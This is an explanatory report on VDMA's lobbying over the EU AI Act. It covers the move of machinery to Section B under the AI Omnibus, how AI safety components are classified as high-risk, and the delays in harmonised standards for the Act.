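# VDMA on carrying out the EU AI Act: harmonised standards, high-risk guidelines and compliance burden

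## VDMA and the two laws its members must follow

VDMA is the German association of companies that build machines and industrial plants. In its policy programme for 2026, *Wachstumsimpulse schaffen, Reformen umsetzen!* (2026), VDMA reports about 3,500 German and European member companies and describes itself as a platform for 35 trade associations. A September 2025 letter from its president to a German minister, *Umsetzung der EU-Entwaldungsverordnung (EUDR)* (2025), gives the number of members as 3,600. The industry as a whole employs about three million people in the EU, more than 1.2 million of them in Germany, and 97% of its companies across the EU are small or medium-sized. Over 90% of the 195 companies that answered the question for a 2025 VDMA report want to bring AI into their processes, products or services by 2028.

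Two EU laws matter most for those plans. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is the EU's safety law for machines and replaces the Machinery Directive from January 2027. Until July 2026, a company that gave AI a safety task in a machine had to prepare for both laws. VDMA lobbied against this requirement, and lawmakers then changed it. Much of what VDMA wrote about the AI Act before July 2026 therefore describes duties that no longer apply to machine makers in the same way.

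VDMA lobbies in Brussels and Berlin, and much of its work on the AI Act is public. German law requires lobbyists to disclose which legislation they try to influence, and VDMA filed its entry, the Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2026), in June 2024. The entry lists two papers. The first, dated 13 March 2025, is for members of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The second, dated 22 April 2026, is a four-page paper for the federal labour and economics ministries. A group named "Team AI Regulation" issued the April paper as part of a series that VDMA calls short positions. VDMA's other public work on the Act consists of press statements, factsheets and longer position papers.

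### How EU product law works

EU product law divides the work between politicians, engineers and manufacturers. Parliament and the Council set the safety goals. For machines, these are the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The requirements are general. For example, they say that a machine must not start unexpectedly, but they don't specify how many milliseconds a robot arm may take to stop.

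That sort of detail comes from standards. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies, and experts draft it. It becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies don't have to follow it, but those that do gain a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company that chooses its own technical solution has to prove that its product meets those requirements.

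Machinery must undergo a conformity assessment before it is sold. For most machines, the manufacturer does this alone by assessing the risks, compiling a technical file, signing a declaration and putting the CE mark on the product. For certain machines and components, the law requires a check by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do this.

The AI Act follows the same plan. Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must manage risks, use suitable training data, document the system, keep automatic logs, allow for human oversight and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Harmonised standards should again supply the detail and the presumption of conformity. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

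### Why machines fell under both laws

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU product laws that the Act connects to in two sections, A and B, which VDMA's papers call "Part A" and "Part B". The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under a Section A law, in addition to that law's own requirements. Products under a Section B law, such as aircraft, are subject to the duties only once the EU writes them into that product's own legislation. When the AI Act passed in 2024, machinery was the first item in Section A.

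A forklift truck might have a camera and an AI system that brakes when somebody steps in front of it. If that system counted as high-risk, the manufacturer would have had to assess the truck's risks under machinery law and the AI's risks under the AI Act, document both, and show conformity with both laws. VDMA calls this double regulation.

Other industry groups emphasised procedure. ZVEI, the association of the German electrical and digital industry, argued in its *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026) that the aim was one assessment process with the same level of protection, and no second certification for the same product. It said 48 trade associations supported that position. The law that eventually settled the matter, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), contains support for both sides of the argument over whether the two laws duplicate each other.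 In recital 37 (recitals are the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law), lawmakers state that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias or unpredictable model behaviour, and complements product law "without duplicating" it. They also cite Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3), which let a company include the AI checks in the risk and quality management it already runs. In recital 42, they concede that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps".

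These two statements are compatible. The two laws differ a good deal in substance, because the AI Act covers training data, which a guard-rail inspection would never examine. They overlap in the files, risk assessments and procedures they require, and this burdens small companies most because the same few engineers have to produce all of them. VDMA therefore has a strong complaint about paperwork but a much weaker case that the AI Act added nothing.

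### What VDMA asked for

VDMA has supported the idea of an EU law on AI from the start. Its September 2021 factsheet on the Commission's first proposal, *Vorschlag für ein EU-KI-Gesetz* (2021), backed a European legal framework but asked for a leaner one. In its Lobbyregister entry, VDMA supports harmonised rules because they prevent 27 national versions, and it accepts that basic rules are necessary to limit threats to fundamental rights and to win acceptance for the technology. It worries that the Act unsettles smaller companies and slows down AI for uses too narrow to sell in large numbers.

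The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, to simplify the AI Act. In a statement on the trilogue, where Parliament and Council negotiate a text with the Commission's help, VDMA's deputy executive director Hartmut Rauen described the Omnibus as the last chance to make the Act suitable for small and medium-sized companies. He argued that the Act as it stood was causing uncertainty and delaying the spread of industrial AI, and that simplifying it would open no loopholes, since "machine safety is already strictly regulated – including the use of AI".

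The point about delay looks less clear-cut in light of VDMA's own figures. According to the survey results in its 2026 programme, the biggest obstacle to using AI is finding qualified staff, which 45% of 144 companies named. Regulation may well rank lower and still do harm, but relief from the AI Act would not make qualified staff easier to find.

The short position of 22 April 2026 is blunter and more technical than Rauen's statement. In it, VDMA insists that at least the Machinery Regulation must move from Section A to Section B, and complains that negotiators added complicated new provisions to this simple idea. VDMA says lawmakers should keep the original text if they cannot agree on a substantial simplification, because a "halfway solution" might create even more confusion.

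The rest of the paper deals with the Council presidency's compromise, in case the move failed. The compromise would have let the Commission use implementing acts to switch off parts of the AI Act wherever a product law already contained similar AI requirements. VDMA objected that the Council has very little power to stop an implementing act, and preferred delegated acts, which either Parliament or the Council can block. It thought a general conflict rule, modelled on Article 9 of the Machinery Regulation, would be better still. The AI Act would then give way automatically to the extent that a more specific product law covered the same risk. VDMA also wanted a narrower definition of "safety component" and a guarantee that a machine would not need a notified body merely because it contained high-risk AI.

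In its April paper, VDMA asked lawmakers not to add wording about changes to the essential health and safety requirements, and pointed them to Article 8 and Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which already contained proper requirements of this kind.

### The deal of May 2026

At the same time, company owners at the Hannover Messe, the industrial trade fair, appealed to German Chancellor Friedrich Merz to stop the flood of new rules, and he promised to free industrial AI from a framework he considered too restrictive. Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026) reports this exchange. The fair's organisers have an obvious interest in making the fair seem important, but Rauen's statement also welcomes the chancellor's call.

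A trilogue round in late April collapsed over how to treat high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety law, Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. About a week later, in the early hours of 7 May, the negotiators reached a provisional agreement after what Bracy, in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, called another marathon negotiation. Under the agreement, machinery would move to Section B. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this amendment came at short notice and long remained contentious.

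The digital association Bitkom praised the end of duplicate testing and documentation but thought the compromise fell short of what was possible and necessary (*EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act*, 2026). The European technology association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed a major win for manufacturers but regretted that medical devices had stayed in Section A (*AI omnibus*, 2026). According to Köver, the consumer organisation BEUC objected that machines whose failure can injure people would no longer be covered by AI oversight.

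Parliament and Council signed the final text on 8 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. VDMA won its main demand from the April paper. It also got delegated acts instead of implementing acts, though that clause now applies only to the products that remain in Section A. It did not get a merger of the two sections for all products, which it had called the most elegant solution. The new law also orders new health and safety requirements for AI in machines, which VDMA seems to have argued against in that one sentence.

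### What Section B means for a machine maker

Only a small part of the AI Act still applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Under the amended Article 2(2), this part consists of Article 6(1), which determines whether the AI is high-risk, Article 60a on testing under real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which amend other laws and contain transitional and review clauses. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for trying out new AI, will apply once the EU has written the high-risk requirements into machinery law. This limit on the Act covers AI in the machines a company sells. If the company also uses an AI system to screen job applicants, the AI Act still applies to that use.

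A delegated act replaces the direct duties. This is a measure by which the Commission amends parts of a law under powers given to it by Parliament and Council. Under a new paragraph in Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III. These must reflect the AI Act's core technical requirements and its rules on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and Council each have two months to object and can extend that by two more, so the Commission would be wise to finish by the end of March 2028.

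Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, lawmakers also allow a manufacturer to follow the ones written for the AI Act and claim the presumption of conformity on that basis. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), lawyers who summarised the provisional deal for industrial clients, warn that companies must still assess risks now, even without these standards, and that a company that wants to avoid liability should also take account of the current state of science and technology.

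### The unions' objection

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) considers the move a mistake. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake never engages, and afterwards there is no record from which to determine whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault. They argue that the AI Act has binding rules for such systems, while the Machinery Regulation currently has no equivalent. Lawmakers have therefore left the safeguards unsettled until the Commission acts, to remove a duplication that the AI Act already had the means to prevent.

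Rauen made his statement before the May deal, so he was not replying to ETUC, but their positions conflict. If machine safety law already regulates AI strictly, workers lose nothing from the move. The amending regulation supports the unions on this point. In it, Parliament and Council called it "crucial" that the Machinery Regulation take in requirements for high-risk AI, and they ordered the Commission to act by a set date. They would probably not have done so if Annex III already offered the same protection. This does not prove that Annex III leaves AI out. A manufacturer also remains responsible for a safe machine whatever technology controls it, so Rauen's statement holds for the machine as a whole, but he is too confident about the AI inside it.

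In ETUC's account, Ståhl and Romani write that the AI Act's obligations "no longer apply" to AI safety components in machinery, but those obligations had not yet begun to apply. The original Act would have introduced them for AI in products in August 2027, and the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for products that stayed in Section A, including toys and medical devices. The delegated act for machinery must apply by the same day, so if the Commission meets that deadline, workers who use machinery will wait no longer for protection than patients will.

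The unions' worry about content is better founded. For products in Section A, the Commission may relax AI Act duties only where product law gives "equivalent or higher" protection. For machinery, it must reflect the "relevant" requirements and keep protection "consistent" with the AI Act, which is weaker wording and leaves more to the Commission's judgement. The list of provisions that the delegated act must reflect also omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets out the duties of companies that use high-risk AI. These include an employer's duty to inform workers and their representatives before such a system is used. Machinery law mainly covers manufacturers' duties, so it has no obvious place for this protection.

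The Commission may also adopt the delegated act late. The machinery clauses contain no fallback for a missed deadline, and the EU's record with AI standards is not reassuring. Ståhl and Romani are right that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. If the delegated act is not in place by August 2028, a manufacturer could follow every AI Act standard, but the new AI requirements in Annex III, which the presumption of conformity is supposed to cover, would not yet exist.

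## Deciding whether a machine's AI counts as high-risk

Machinery has moved to Section B, but a machine maker still has to classify its AI under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law will cover only AI that is high-risk under that article.

Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a talk to German machine-safety specialists on 23 September 2025, took his audience through the test. He is a policy officer for technical regulation at VDMA, and he boiled the article down to two criteria, both of which must hold:

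- The AI serves as a safety component of a product that falls under one of the laws in Annex I, or the AI is itself such a product.
- That law requires a third party to assess the product before sale.

VDMA also has a step-by-step guide on its *Technical Regulation* page for deciding whether a machine's AI counts as high-risk. A company can still follow the two steps in VDMA guidance from before July 2026.

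### Two definitions of "safety component"

Gorenflos López put the definitions from the two laws side by side. They differ in almost every element:

| | AI Act, 2024 wording | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and failure | One is enough: the component performs a safety function, or its failure is dangerous | Both: the component exists to ensure a safety function, and its failure is dangerous |
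| What is in danger | People's health and safety, or property | People's safety |
| Separate sale | Makes no difference | Necessary |
| Role in the machine | Makes no difference | The machine can work without it, or normal components can replace it |

The steering software of a driverless warehouse truck is a safety component under the AI Act, because the truck can run somebody over if the software fails. It isn't one under the Machinery Regulation, because its purpose is to steer and the truck can't drive without it. A camera that a robot maker builds into its own robots to protect workers also falls outside the Machinery Regulation's definition, because the maker never sells it separately.

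According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only the AI Act's definition counts for the first criterion. A machine maker still needs the Machinery Regulation's definition, because that regulation uses its own term when it lists the products that need an outside check.

### How the Commission reads the term

The Commission consulted on the high-risk rules in June and July 2025. The German Bar Association's reply, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the implementation of the AI Act's rules* (2025), reproduces the questionnaire. The Commission described eight kinds of component, from AI that triggers a safe stop to AI that only improves performance, and asked which the definition covered.

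The lawyers sent back some awkward cases, including a hydraulic press with AI that predicts when the press needs maintenance. They asked whether such AI is always a safety component, because good maintenance prevents dangerous failures, or only if it controls something like the emergency stop. They also asked whether an AI system stops being a safety component when a backup takes over after a fault.

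It is unclear whether VDMA replied to this consultation or to the one on the draft guidelines. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026) lists only the two papers already mentioned. The March 2025 paper predates the first consultation, and the April 2026 paper predates the Commission's draft. The register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, so a reply to Brussels would not necessarily appear there.

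The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the guidelines were due by 2 February. In the draft, the Commission splits the AI Act's definition of a safety component into two tests, and a system that meets either one qualifies.

A system passes the intent test if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The evidence of that intent is in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The Commission includes AI that detects dangerous situations, blocks a machine from starting, triggers a safe stop or supervises another safety system. It also includes AI that detects when maintenance is due, if skipping that maintenance could hurt somebody.

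That largely answers the lawyers' question about the press. AI that watches for wear in safety-related parts can be a safety component even if it only sends a message to a technician. The DIHK, which represents Germany's chambers of commerce and industry, took a narrower view in its comments on the guidelines. It treated predictive maintenance as an assistive technology and wanted the high-risk class to focus on AI that is safety-critical and autonomous.

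The failure test concerns what happens when the system goes wrong. The provider's description of its product matters much less here. The evidence is the system's architecture and an analysis of its possible failures: missed detections, false alarms, delays, outages and gradual loss of accuracy. The danger must be more than theoretical, and financial loss or inconvenience doesn't count. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system built to save chemicals by directing a farm sprayer. It may still be a safety component, because it can endanger people nearby if it takes too little account of them.

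The Commission ties the failure test to the product as a whole, which suggests that a reliable independent backup could take a system out of that test, because the system's failure would no longer endanger anyone. The backup would not take the system out of the intent test, because it doesn't change what the maker built the system to do.

The Commission extended the deadline for its consultation on the draft from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company. As of early December, the May draft appears to be the latest version. It isn't binding, and the Commission will have to revise it because it quotes the definition that the AI Omnibus has since replaced.

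### When machinery law requires an outside check

The second criterion leads to Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, where Part A has two entries on AI. Item 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Item 6 covers machines with embedded systems of this kind that are not sold separately, and the notified body then checks only the embedded system.

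Article 25(2) gives the manufacturer three routes, none of which lets it assess the AI without a notified body. The notified body can examine a specimen of the product type, after which the manufacturer controls its own production. Alternatively, the notified body can assess the manufacturer's full quality assurance system or verify an individual unit.

The term "self-evolving" is difficult to interpret. Recital 55 exempts software that can neither learn nor evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. Gorenflos López placed this software at one end of a scale and, at the other, software that can learn and evolve and whose functions are not fully defined in advance. He told his audience that many gradations between the two were conceivable and advised them to think like lawyers. He suggested that an official guide might clear this up, but put a question mark after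 the suggestion.

If a company trains a neural network to recognise people, freezes it and installs the same version in every machine, the AI Act still treats it as AI, because the Act's definition doesn't require a system to keep learning after sale. It is much less certain whether the network's behaviour is "self-evolving". The company can argue that the network no longer evolves and that a test of the frozen version holds for every copy. An authority can answer that the behaviour came from machine learning, that no engineer wrote its rules, and that the exemption was meant for conventionally programmed software. The company's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but relying on it to put a safety system on the market without a notified body is risky.

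Part B of the annex lists further products, including certain hand-loaded metal presses and protective devices that detect people. Their manufacturers may assess conformity themselves if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A manufacturer might conclude that the law doesn't "require" third-party assessment of such a product and that its AI therefore can't be high-risk.

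The Commission rejects this conclusion in paragraphs 57 to 59 of its draft. It argues that a manufacturer may choose its assessment procedure but not its risk class. It bases the class on the legislature's decision to put the product under stricter scrutiny, and it counts self-assessment with compulsory use of harmonised standards as an equivalent form of that scrutiny. It therefore treats a safety component in a Part B product as high-risk.

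This goes beyond the wording of Article 6(1), which mentions only third-party assessment. The Commission also cites a recital from the EU's toy safety law, which is rather weak support for a rule about presses. The AI Omnibus does support the Commission's position, however. Under the amended Article 43(3), a high-risk classification does not take away a manufacturer's option to rely on harmonised standards. That provision would be pointless if products with this option could never be high-risk.

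### The wording VDMA wanted

In its April 2026 paper, VDMA supported the Council presidency's plan to narrow the definition of a safety component and proposed an addition. Under this addition, a component would fulfil a safety function only if it was "not necessary in order for that product to function" or if normal components could replace it. VDMA said it wanted to match the Machinery Regulation.

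The addition was aimed at AI that protects people while also doing the machine's main job. For example, a driverless truck's perception software finds the route and spots pedestrians, and the truck can't drive without it. There is a reasonable case for treating such software separately, because its maker can't isolate the safety function, so the high-risk duties spread to the whole control system. But mistakes in this software can injure people directly, so a safety law that excluded it would have a large gap.

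VDMA's sentence would probably have changed little, because it qualified only the part of the definition about safety functions, not the part about dangerous failures. The truck's software would no longer have fulfilled a "safety function", but it would still have been a safety component because its failure can cause a collision. To match the Machinery Regulation, VDMA would have had to require that a component meet both parts of the definition and be sold separately.

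Parliament and the Council left out VDMA's sentence. The definition in the European Union's amending regulation keeps both tests, but whether a component has a safety function now depends only on whether the provider intended it to prevent or reduce danger. The definition also still covers danger to property, which the version in VDMA's paper omitted.

Lawmakers also added three paragraphs to Article 6. Under paragraph 1a, AI is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Such a system still counts as a safety component under paragraph 1b if its failure would endanger health and safety. Under paragraph 1c, a third-party assessment no longer satisfies the second criterion if the product needs it only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.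 The new paragraphs apply from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

In recital 7, lawmakers justify the changes by saying the old definition risked classifying too much AI as high-risk. Yet the new text stays very close to the Commission's draft guidelines, including the list of harmless purposes. Putting this in the law itself gives companies more certainty, but probably not many more exemptions.

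### A camera that stops a robot

An AI system that stops a robot when a camera shows a person entering its cell closely matches the Commission's machinery example of a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injury. Whether the system counts as high-risk also depends on how it works and how the company sells it.

Before the AI Omnibus, a system that kept learning fell under Part A and was high-risk, so the AI Act's duties would have applied to it directly. If the company froze the model and built it into the cell, it could argue that the AI was not high-risk because neither Part A nor Part B covered the product. If it sold the same frozen model separately as a protective device, Part B applied, and on the Commission's reading the AI was high-risk even when the company assessed it alone.

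The AI Omnibus leaves the classification unchanged in all of these cases. The high-risk duties now have to come from the Commission's delegated act, due by August 2028. But the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and from then on a self-evolving safety system needs an outside check by a notified body, even if the delegated act isn't finished. The move to Section B therefore doesn't allow companies with such systems to wait until 2028.

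### An AI that only raises output

An AI system that sets the job order and speed of a packaging line to increase hourly output has no safety purpose, so only the failure test matters. If a separate safety controller limits the speed and stops the line when somebody opens a guard, a bad decision by the AI can only reduce output. The AI is then not a safety component and not high-risk, either before or after the AI Omnibus.

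A different design can change the answer. The Commission gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. It is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is to save energy. The same reasoning would apply to an optimiser that could drive a machine too fast to stop in time.

Even this dangerous optimiser is high-risk only if the product meets the second criterion. A packaging line doesn't fall under Part A merely because it contains an optimiser, since item 6 covers AI that ensures a safety function. Unless the line needs a third-party assessment for some other reason, the AI is not high-risk. Similar software on a hand-loaded press that Part B already lists is high-risk under the Commission's reading. The AI Act borrows its risk classes from product law, with the odd result that the same fault counts in one machine and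 not in the other.

The AI Omnibus doesn't change these answers either. The maker of the harmless optimiser can now cite paragraph 1a, but it still needs a failure analysis to show that paragraph 1b doesn't apply. Ahmadi and Haas advise manufacturers to document their classification and settle borderline cases early, especially those between assistance and safety-critical control.

### High-risk uses outside machine safety

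AI can also be high-risk because of its use, under Article 6(2) and Annex III of the AI Act. The annex covers eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The AI Act's duties apply directly to these uses from 2 December 2027, despite the move to Section B.

The high-risk category for employment affects almost every machine maker of any size. A company that buys software to screen job applicants is a deployer, the Act's term for a business that uses an AI system under its own authority. It must assign competent people to oversee the software and must keep the software's logs for at least six months. A machine maker can also be a provider in this field, for example if it sells production software that assigns tasks to individual workers based on their behaviour.

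Gorenflos López also drew attention to critical infrastructure. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A manufacturer of pumps or turbines may supply such a system. The third-party criterion doesn't apply here, so the breadth of "safety component" matters even more. Components used solely for cybersecurity are exempt.

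A camera that watches a machine operator may fall under the AI Act's rules on biometrics. The Act prohibits emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, and Annex III makes permitted emotion recognition high-risk. Detecting tiredness is not emotion recognition under the Act, so a camera that warns a sleepy excavator driver isn't high-risk on that ground. It may still be a safety component of the excavator, because its purpose is to prevent accidents.

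Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, so software that evaluates applicants' personal characteristics to rank them remains high-risk. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in the EU database.

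## Proving conformity while the standards are unfinished

A company that knows its AI is high-risk has to prove that the AI meets the requirements, and the usual way is to follow harmonised standards. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them for the AI Act, and the work went to JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. In his September 2025 talk, Gorenflos López listed the ten subjects of the request:

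1. risk management
2. governance and quality of the data sets used to build AI systems
3. record-keeping through built-in logging
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management for providers
10. conformity assessment

Subjects 1 to 8 correspond to the Act's technical requirements for the AI system, and subject 9 concerns the company that provides it. None is specific to machines, so a company will still have to work out what "robustness" means for a camera in a dusty factory.

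### What a company loses without a standard

Without a harmonised standard, a company loses the presumption of conformity. It has to show why its own technical solution is good enough, and an authority may disagree after the machines are on the market. In a newsletter on the delay, Smith describes this route as more complex and more costly.

Some manufacturers also lose the right to assess their own products. A maker of hand-loaded presses has to use a notified body if any of the standards it needs for self-assessment is missing. The original AI Act set the same condition for the AI inside such a product. Smith recalls that nearly all makers of radio equipment also had to plan for an expensive check by a notified body until the EU harmonised a set of cybersecurity standards in 2025.

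Self-evolving safety systems need assessment by a notified body with or without a harmonised standard. For their makers, a standard would mainly establish in advance what that body should check.

### VDMA's part in writing standards

VDMA funds and staffs NAM, the mechanical engineering committee of the German standards body DIN. According to VDMA's *Securing Europe's Competitive Edge on the International Market* (2025), NAM ran 14 committee secretariats at the European standards body CEN and 17 at the international body ISO in 2024. NAM has 3,029 experts from 1,725 companies on 329 committees. A secretariat organises a committee's work, so VDMA has a strong position in standards for machines.

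This doesn't show that VDMA has a seat on JTC 21. Gorenflos López labelled some of his slides as JTC 21 material, so he had seen the committee's plans, but people outside the committee can use its slides too. Individual experts from member companies may well take part through DIN, although there is no firm evidence of that either.

The role of some other groups is easier to trace. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, with contributing to the first AI standard from the beginning. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about how these standards are developed.

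### VDMA's forecast of September 2025

The standards were already late when VDMA made its forecast. Smith gives August 2025 as the original target. Gorenflos López said they should be ready by 2 February 2026 at the latest, six months before most of the AI Act was due to apply. The plan at the time was to finish most of them between 9 July and 12 December 2026, but he expected most to slip by at least another 12 months.

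He also showed how JTC 21 hoped to get from a first working draft to publication in a year:

| Step | Planned time |
|---|---|
| Send out the first working draft | 4 weeks |
| First round of resolving comments | 10 weeks |
| First administrative phase | 2 weeks |
| Enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote | 12 weeks |
| Second round of resolving comments | 10 weeks |
| Second administrative phase | 2 weeks |
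| Formal vote | 8 weeks |
| Third administrative phase | 4 weeks |
| Total | 52 weeks |

The plan relied on three concessions. Translation would come afterwards, CEN and CENELEC's joint management centre would fast-track the paperwork, and the drafts would skip the HAS assessment, in which outside consultants check on the Commission's behalf whether a draft standard satisfies the law.

These concessions save administrative time, but they don't help experts to agree. Resolving comments takes 20 of the 52 weeks and is the part a committee can control least. Gorenflos López's comparison with the normal process includes a hard-to-predict stage that can last up to 34 weeks. This work may be difficult because, according to Smith, JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and the Commission asked it to standardise matters that have no established state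 of the art.

If the delay were exactly 12 months, the standards would arrive between 9 July and 12 December 2027. The AI Act's duties for AI in products were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. The earliest standards would have come 24 days before that date and the latest 132 days after it, so some companies would have had to comply before they could read the standard. The AI Omnibus moved the start date to 2 August 2028, which would give companies roughly eight to thirteen months between the standards' arrival and the start of the duties.

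The schedule is tighter for AI that is high-risk because of its use, such as software that ranks job applicants. The duties for these systems begin on 2 December 2027. On the same forecast, the earliest standards would arrive 146 days before that date and the latest ten days after it.

Even these figures are a little optimistic, because VDMA forecast a delay of "at least" 12 months and a finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

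### One standard by late 2026

On 30 October 2025, about five weeks after the talk, CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up their work, Prickett reports in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, one measure allows them to publish a draft directly after a positive vote at the enquiry stage. Skipping the formal vote would save eight weeks. The new target was the fourth quarter of 2026.

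So far, this has produced one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, so the last formal step took about eleven weeks. No second AI standard appears to have reached the Official Journal by early December, a few days before the end of the period in which most were due. VDMA was right to expect a further delay, though whether 12 months was a good estimate will not be clear until 2027.

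EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a provider to have a system for controlling how it develops, documents and maintains its AI. The standard helps a company organise its work, but it doesn't specify how often a person detector may miss somebody, so CEN-CENELEC's claim that it "changes everything" is overstated. The standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity are still to come.

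Lawmakers accepted the complaint about late standards. In recitals 2 and 40 of the EU's amending regulation, they cite the delay and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected and why the high-risk duties had to start later.

### The freedom to choose a procedure

VDMA supported the Council presidency's plan to guarantee in Article 43 that companies wanting to avoid a notified body keep their choice of conformity assessment procedure even when high-risk AI is involved. The adopted article includes this guarantee in nearly the same words as VDMA's April 2026 paper.

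VDMA also suggested changing the condition attached to this choice so that it refers to harmonised standards "and/or other recognised means" under the product laws, including common specifications. It seems to have wanted manufacturers to be able to rely on more kinds of evidence. Lawmakers kept the stricter rule, under which a manufacturer may opt to self-assess only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI.

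Manufacturers cannot meet this condition with the current standards. The only AI standard that the Commission has cited covers quality management, which is in Section 3, but self-assessment depends on the technical requirements in Section 2. If the duties applied today, a manufacturer would still need a notified body, despite formally having a free choice of procedure.

Article 43 no longer applies to AI in machinery because of the move to Section B. It remains important for companies that make Section A products such as lifts or pressure equipment.

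### A fallback written by the Commission

If standards are missing, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that also give a presumption of conformity. VDMA accepts them as a temporary substitute but wants tight limits. In an October 2025 paper, VDMA argued that the Commission must always ask the standards bodies first, and may write its own rules only in five cases:

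- The standards bodies reject the request.
- They take unduly long.
- The finished standard doesn't satisfy the law's essential requirements.
- The finished standard doesn't satisfy the request.
- The Commission has not cited the standard nine months after receiving it.

VDMA also wants a public consultation, a ban on outsourcing the process to private bodies, and, once a suitable standard exists, the repeal of each common specification after a transition period.

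The AI standards probably already count as unduly delayed. So by VDMA's own criteria, the Commission could write common specifications for most of the ten subjects. This might be the quickest way to make self-assessment possible.

VDMA proposes a drafting committee of experts from different interest groups, but says the Commission could save time by restricting access, for example to its own departments and industry representatives. It doesn't want the Commission to use its existing expert groups, because their composition doesn't reflect the markets concerned. The trade union confederation ETUC belongs to one of these groups, the Machinery Expert Group. A committee of only officials and industry representatives could leave out the people who work next to the machines, and a public consultation would only partly make up for that.

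### International standards and a new standardisation law

VDMA would like European standards to be identical to the international ISO and IEC standards wherever possible, apart from an annex linking each clause to EU law. VDMA says that only around 20% of European machinery stays in the internal market, so a separate European standard can force companies to modify products for customers elsewhere. If a European version isn't ready, VDMA suggests that an international standard could temporarily give the presumption of conformity directly.

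Adopting international standards is sensible for a guard rail or an emergency stop, where the danger is the same in every country. It works less well for the AI Act because, as Smith points out, existing international standards don't cover some elements of the Act. A company could follow one and still not meet all the Act's requirements. Adopting these standards would help where they fit, but JTC 21 would have to write the rest.

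VDMA also wants to reform Regulation 1025/2012, the EU law on standardisation. Drafting and accepting a standardisation request takes 1.2 years on average, according to a Commission evaluation that VDMA cites. VDMA would limit the drafting to nine months, set binding dates for each stage, and make one Commission unit responsible for all requests. Committees would receive a preliminary request while a law is still being negotiated, so they could start early.

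Requesting standards early does not guarantee that they will be ready on time. The Commission issued its request for AI standards in May 2023, about a year before lawmakers adopted the AI Act, and the standards are still late.

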